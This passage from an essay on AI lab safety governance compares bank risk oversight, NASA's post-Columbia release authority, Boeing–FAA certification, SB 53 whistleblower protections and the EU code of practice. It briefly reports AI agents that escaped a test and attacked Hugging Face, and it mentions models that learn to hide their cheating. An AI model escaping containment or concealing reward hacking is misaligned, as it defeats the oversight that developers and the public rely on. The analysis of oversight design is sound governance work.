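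Every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so having one doesn't explain why some banks did better. Lower tail risk in the crisis was mainly associated with the quality of the board's oversight, not with the officer's relative pay. But in about 69% of the yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance. An AI company whose directors can't follow a safety evaluation would have the same weakness.

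Banks that scored better on risk management also had higher share returns during the crisis, but not in ordinary years. A chief executive who pays for good risk management may therefore wait a long time for investors to reward it. The wait could be longer in AI, because companies have no record of disasters to learn from that compares with the losses banks can measure every day. A bank's shareholders also bear a good part of its losses, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders.

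Having the head of safety report directly to the board takes up directors' time and may lead the chief executive to treat the head of safety as an informer. It achieves little if the directors can't resist the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, and DeepMind's founders never persuaded Google to accept an independent board.

### A release gate with a veto

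The Columbia investigators wanted to stop shuttle managers from making exceptions for themselves. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters. Under the recommendations that Spaceflight Now published, only a new engineering authority could have waived a technical standard. It would also have decided which events counted as anomalies and independently checked that a shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would have had no responsibility for the schedule or the programme's costs.

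The power to define an anomaly matters because managers no longer have to delay a launch for a fault they have classified as normal. At an AI company, a similar authority would decide whether a strange test result needs an explanation and whether the launch team may skip a late test. Google's Launch Review forum and Meta's chief AI officer make release decisions from inside the lab, so neither has this separation from the schedule.

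A safety veto can be expensive. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day, a four-week delay costs $280 million, even if the model turns out to be safe. Reviewers who bear none of that cost may block releases too often, especially since people will blame them for a disaster but not for a delay. One compromise lets the chief executive overrule the reviewers, but only in writing and with a copy to the board.

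Gates also weaken when nothing goes wrong. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had "no confidence" that vigilance after the accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, so it asked NASA to report every year on its progress towards the new structure.

A shuttle launch was a single event on a known date, while an AI company uses a model internally before release and keeps changing it afterwards. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test, so a review before public release wouldn't have stopped them. An AI company needs to review a model before using it widely inside the company, again before release, and after major updates. NASA also wasn't competing with several rivals that planned to launch similar vehicles within weeks.

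### Approval and inspection by outsiders

Outsiders can protect the public by requiring a regulator's approval before a product goes on sale, or by inspecting products or records and punishing violations. Requiring approval prevents more harm if the regulator is competent, but it also delays every safe product.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had approved the model and had let some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf. According to AirInsight, the House Transportation Committee found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and that several of these employees had failed to give the FAA important safety information. Some of the employees had raised concerns, but only inside Boeing.

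JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists these conflicts among the committee's five main findings, along with production pressure, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes* reports that the committee said Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The FAA's independence did not guarantee protection from commercial pressure either, as its managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

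The evidence that employees withheld information is stronger than the evidence on how often Boeing pressured them. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about "potential undue pressure", but only in June 2019 and March 2020, after both crashes. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also discusses a 2016 survey on undue pressure, so there was concern about it before the crashes. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which is a reason to read its criticism of Boeing and the FAA with some care.

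An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on the company's own staff, because they know the model best. Its job would be harder in some ways, because aviation regulators have decades of experience with what makes an aircraft safe, while there is no agreed standard for a safe frontier model. Models are also replaced much faster than airliners, which stay in production for years. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash between May and September 2026, and a regulator that studied each one as carefully as a new aircraft would finish after the company had replaced it.

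### Protection for staff who object

Boeing's certifying employees could have told the FAA what they knew, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. Whistleblower rules are meant to reduce the risk to employees who make such reports. However, the company must spend time on mistaken or self-serving complaints, and the rules make it more likely that someone discloses trade secrets.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, protects some employees of frontier AI developers from punishment for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who used it every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with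 a director whom the employee accuses.

Retaliation is hard to prove because a manager can cite another reason for a bad review. SB 53 partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is still narrow. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who notices a skipped test may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law may help her. The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Objections to Meta's companion chatbots would probably not have met that threshold. The law also excludes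 risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which would rule out much of Alex Turner's case against Google's Pentagon contract.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to tell employees their rights. Even perfect whistleblower protection only gets a warning to someone with the power to act, who may then ignore it.

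### Independence against access

Evaluators who work beside a model's developers hear about odd results early and know which questions to ask, but they may share the developers' optimism or fear a manager who wants to launch. Evaluators outside the development team can object more freely but may never learn of problems. Staff feared this would happen when Google moved its responsibility team out of DeepMind.

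For a dangerous model, the chance that an evaluator raises the alarm is

F × S

where F is the chance of finding the danger and S is the chance of speaking up after finding it. The table uses invented numbers.

| Evaluators | Find the danger | Speak up if they find it | Raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the developers | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Far from the developers | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Close, with better protection | 80% | 80% | 64% |
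| Far, with better access | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |

With these numbers, moving evaluators into or out of the lab changes almost nothing, because the gain in one factor roughly cancels the loss in the other. Improving the weaker factor helps much more. For evaluators inside the lab, someone without a launch date to meet should decide their pay and promotion. The FAA's arrangement with Boeing did the opposite, leaving those decisions to managers with deadlines to meet.

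Evaluators outside the lab need information most. The Columbia investigators seem to have understood this, because they wanted the independent authority to run the shuttle's hazard reporting systems itself. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, similarly calls for evaluators to see, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning, relevant training data and a version with as few safeguards as possible. It also calls for giving them enough time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

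That is about four weeks, which is longer than the gap between some of Google's Flash releases. Google could start testing one version before releasing the previous one, and the code relaxes some requirements for models that are no more dangerous than earlier ones.

A formal right to information can't fully replace daily contact with a model's developers, so how independent safety evaluators should be from those developers depends on the risk being tested. Outsiders can run a standard test of whether a model helps with biological weapons without knowing much about how the lab trained it. But to look for signs that training taught the model to hide its cheating, evaluators need detailed training records and probably help from people who ran the training.

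A company can also pay for both kinds of evaluator. If the teams in the first two rows worked independently, at least one would raise the alarm about 63% of the time.

### What the law requires inside a company

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following the voluntary code of practice, or show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. SB 53 is also binding but lets companies design most of their own arrangements.

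| Subject | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for risk | An executive who doesn't run research or products monitors it | The company describes its own internal governance |
| Resources | Staff, money, information and compute appropriate to the risk | No requirement |
| The board | A board committee or independent body oversees risk management | Directors see staff reports every quarter |
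| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | The company describes how it uses outside testers |
| Retaliation | Its absence is a sign of a healthy risk culture | Banned for the employees the law covers |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

The code's separation of duties is close to what the Columbia investigators wanted. The head of research or products may manage the risks their work creates, but a different executive should monitor and assess those risks. Meta's published rules make Alexandr Wang responsible for both the lab and its risk ratings, and OpenAI put research and safety under one vice-president. Either company may have another executive monitoring risks. Either could also argue that its arrangement is suitable, because the separation applies "as appropriate" and is only one way to satisfy the code.

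The same word weakens the requirement on resources. A company must provide "appropriate" computing power for managing risk, but the code sets no minimum. The European Commission's guidance on these provisions, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), focuses on who should hold each responsibility, which it treats as the area most in need of clarification. It covers resources in less depth.

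SB 53 fines large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. This gives written promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million, which Google Cloud took in about every four minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of annual turnover, which would exceed $10 billion for Alphabet.

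Coverage under SB 53 depends on how much computing power a company used to train a model, which companies often keep secret. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify as a large developer, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). The $500 million revenue threshold includes affiliated companies' revenue, so a lab inside a large firm can meet it even if the lab itself earns little. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

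European officials have been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. They can now examine models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24 and has opened a channel for whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter in the code of practice for these models had wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

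Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual anonymised report on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. A low number of whistleblower reports could mean that companies are behaving well or that their employees are afraid to report.
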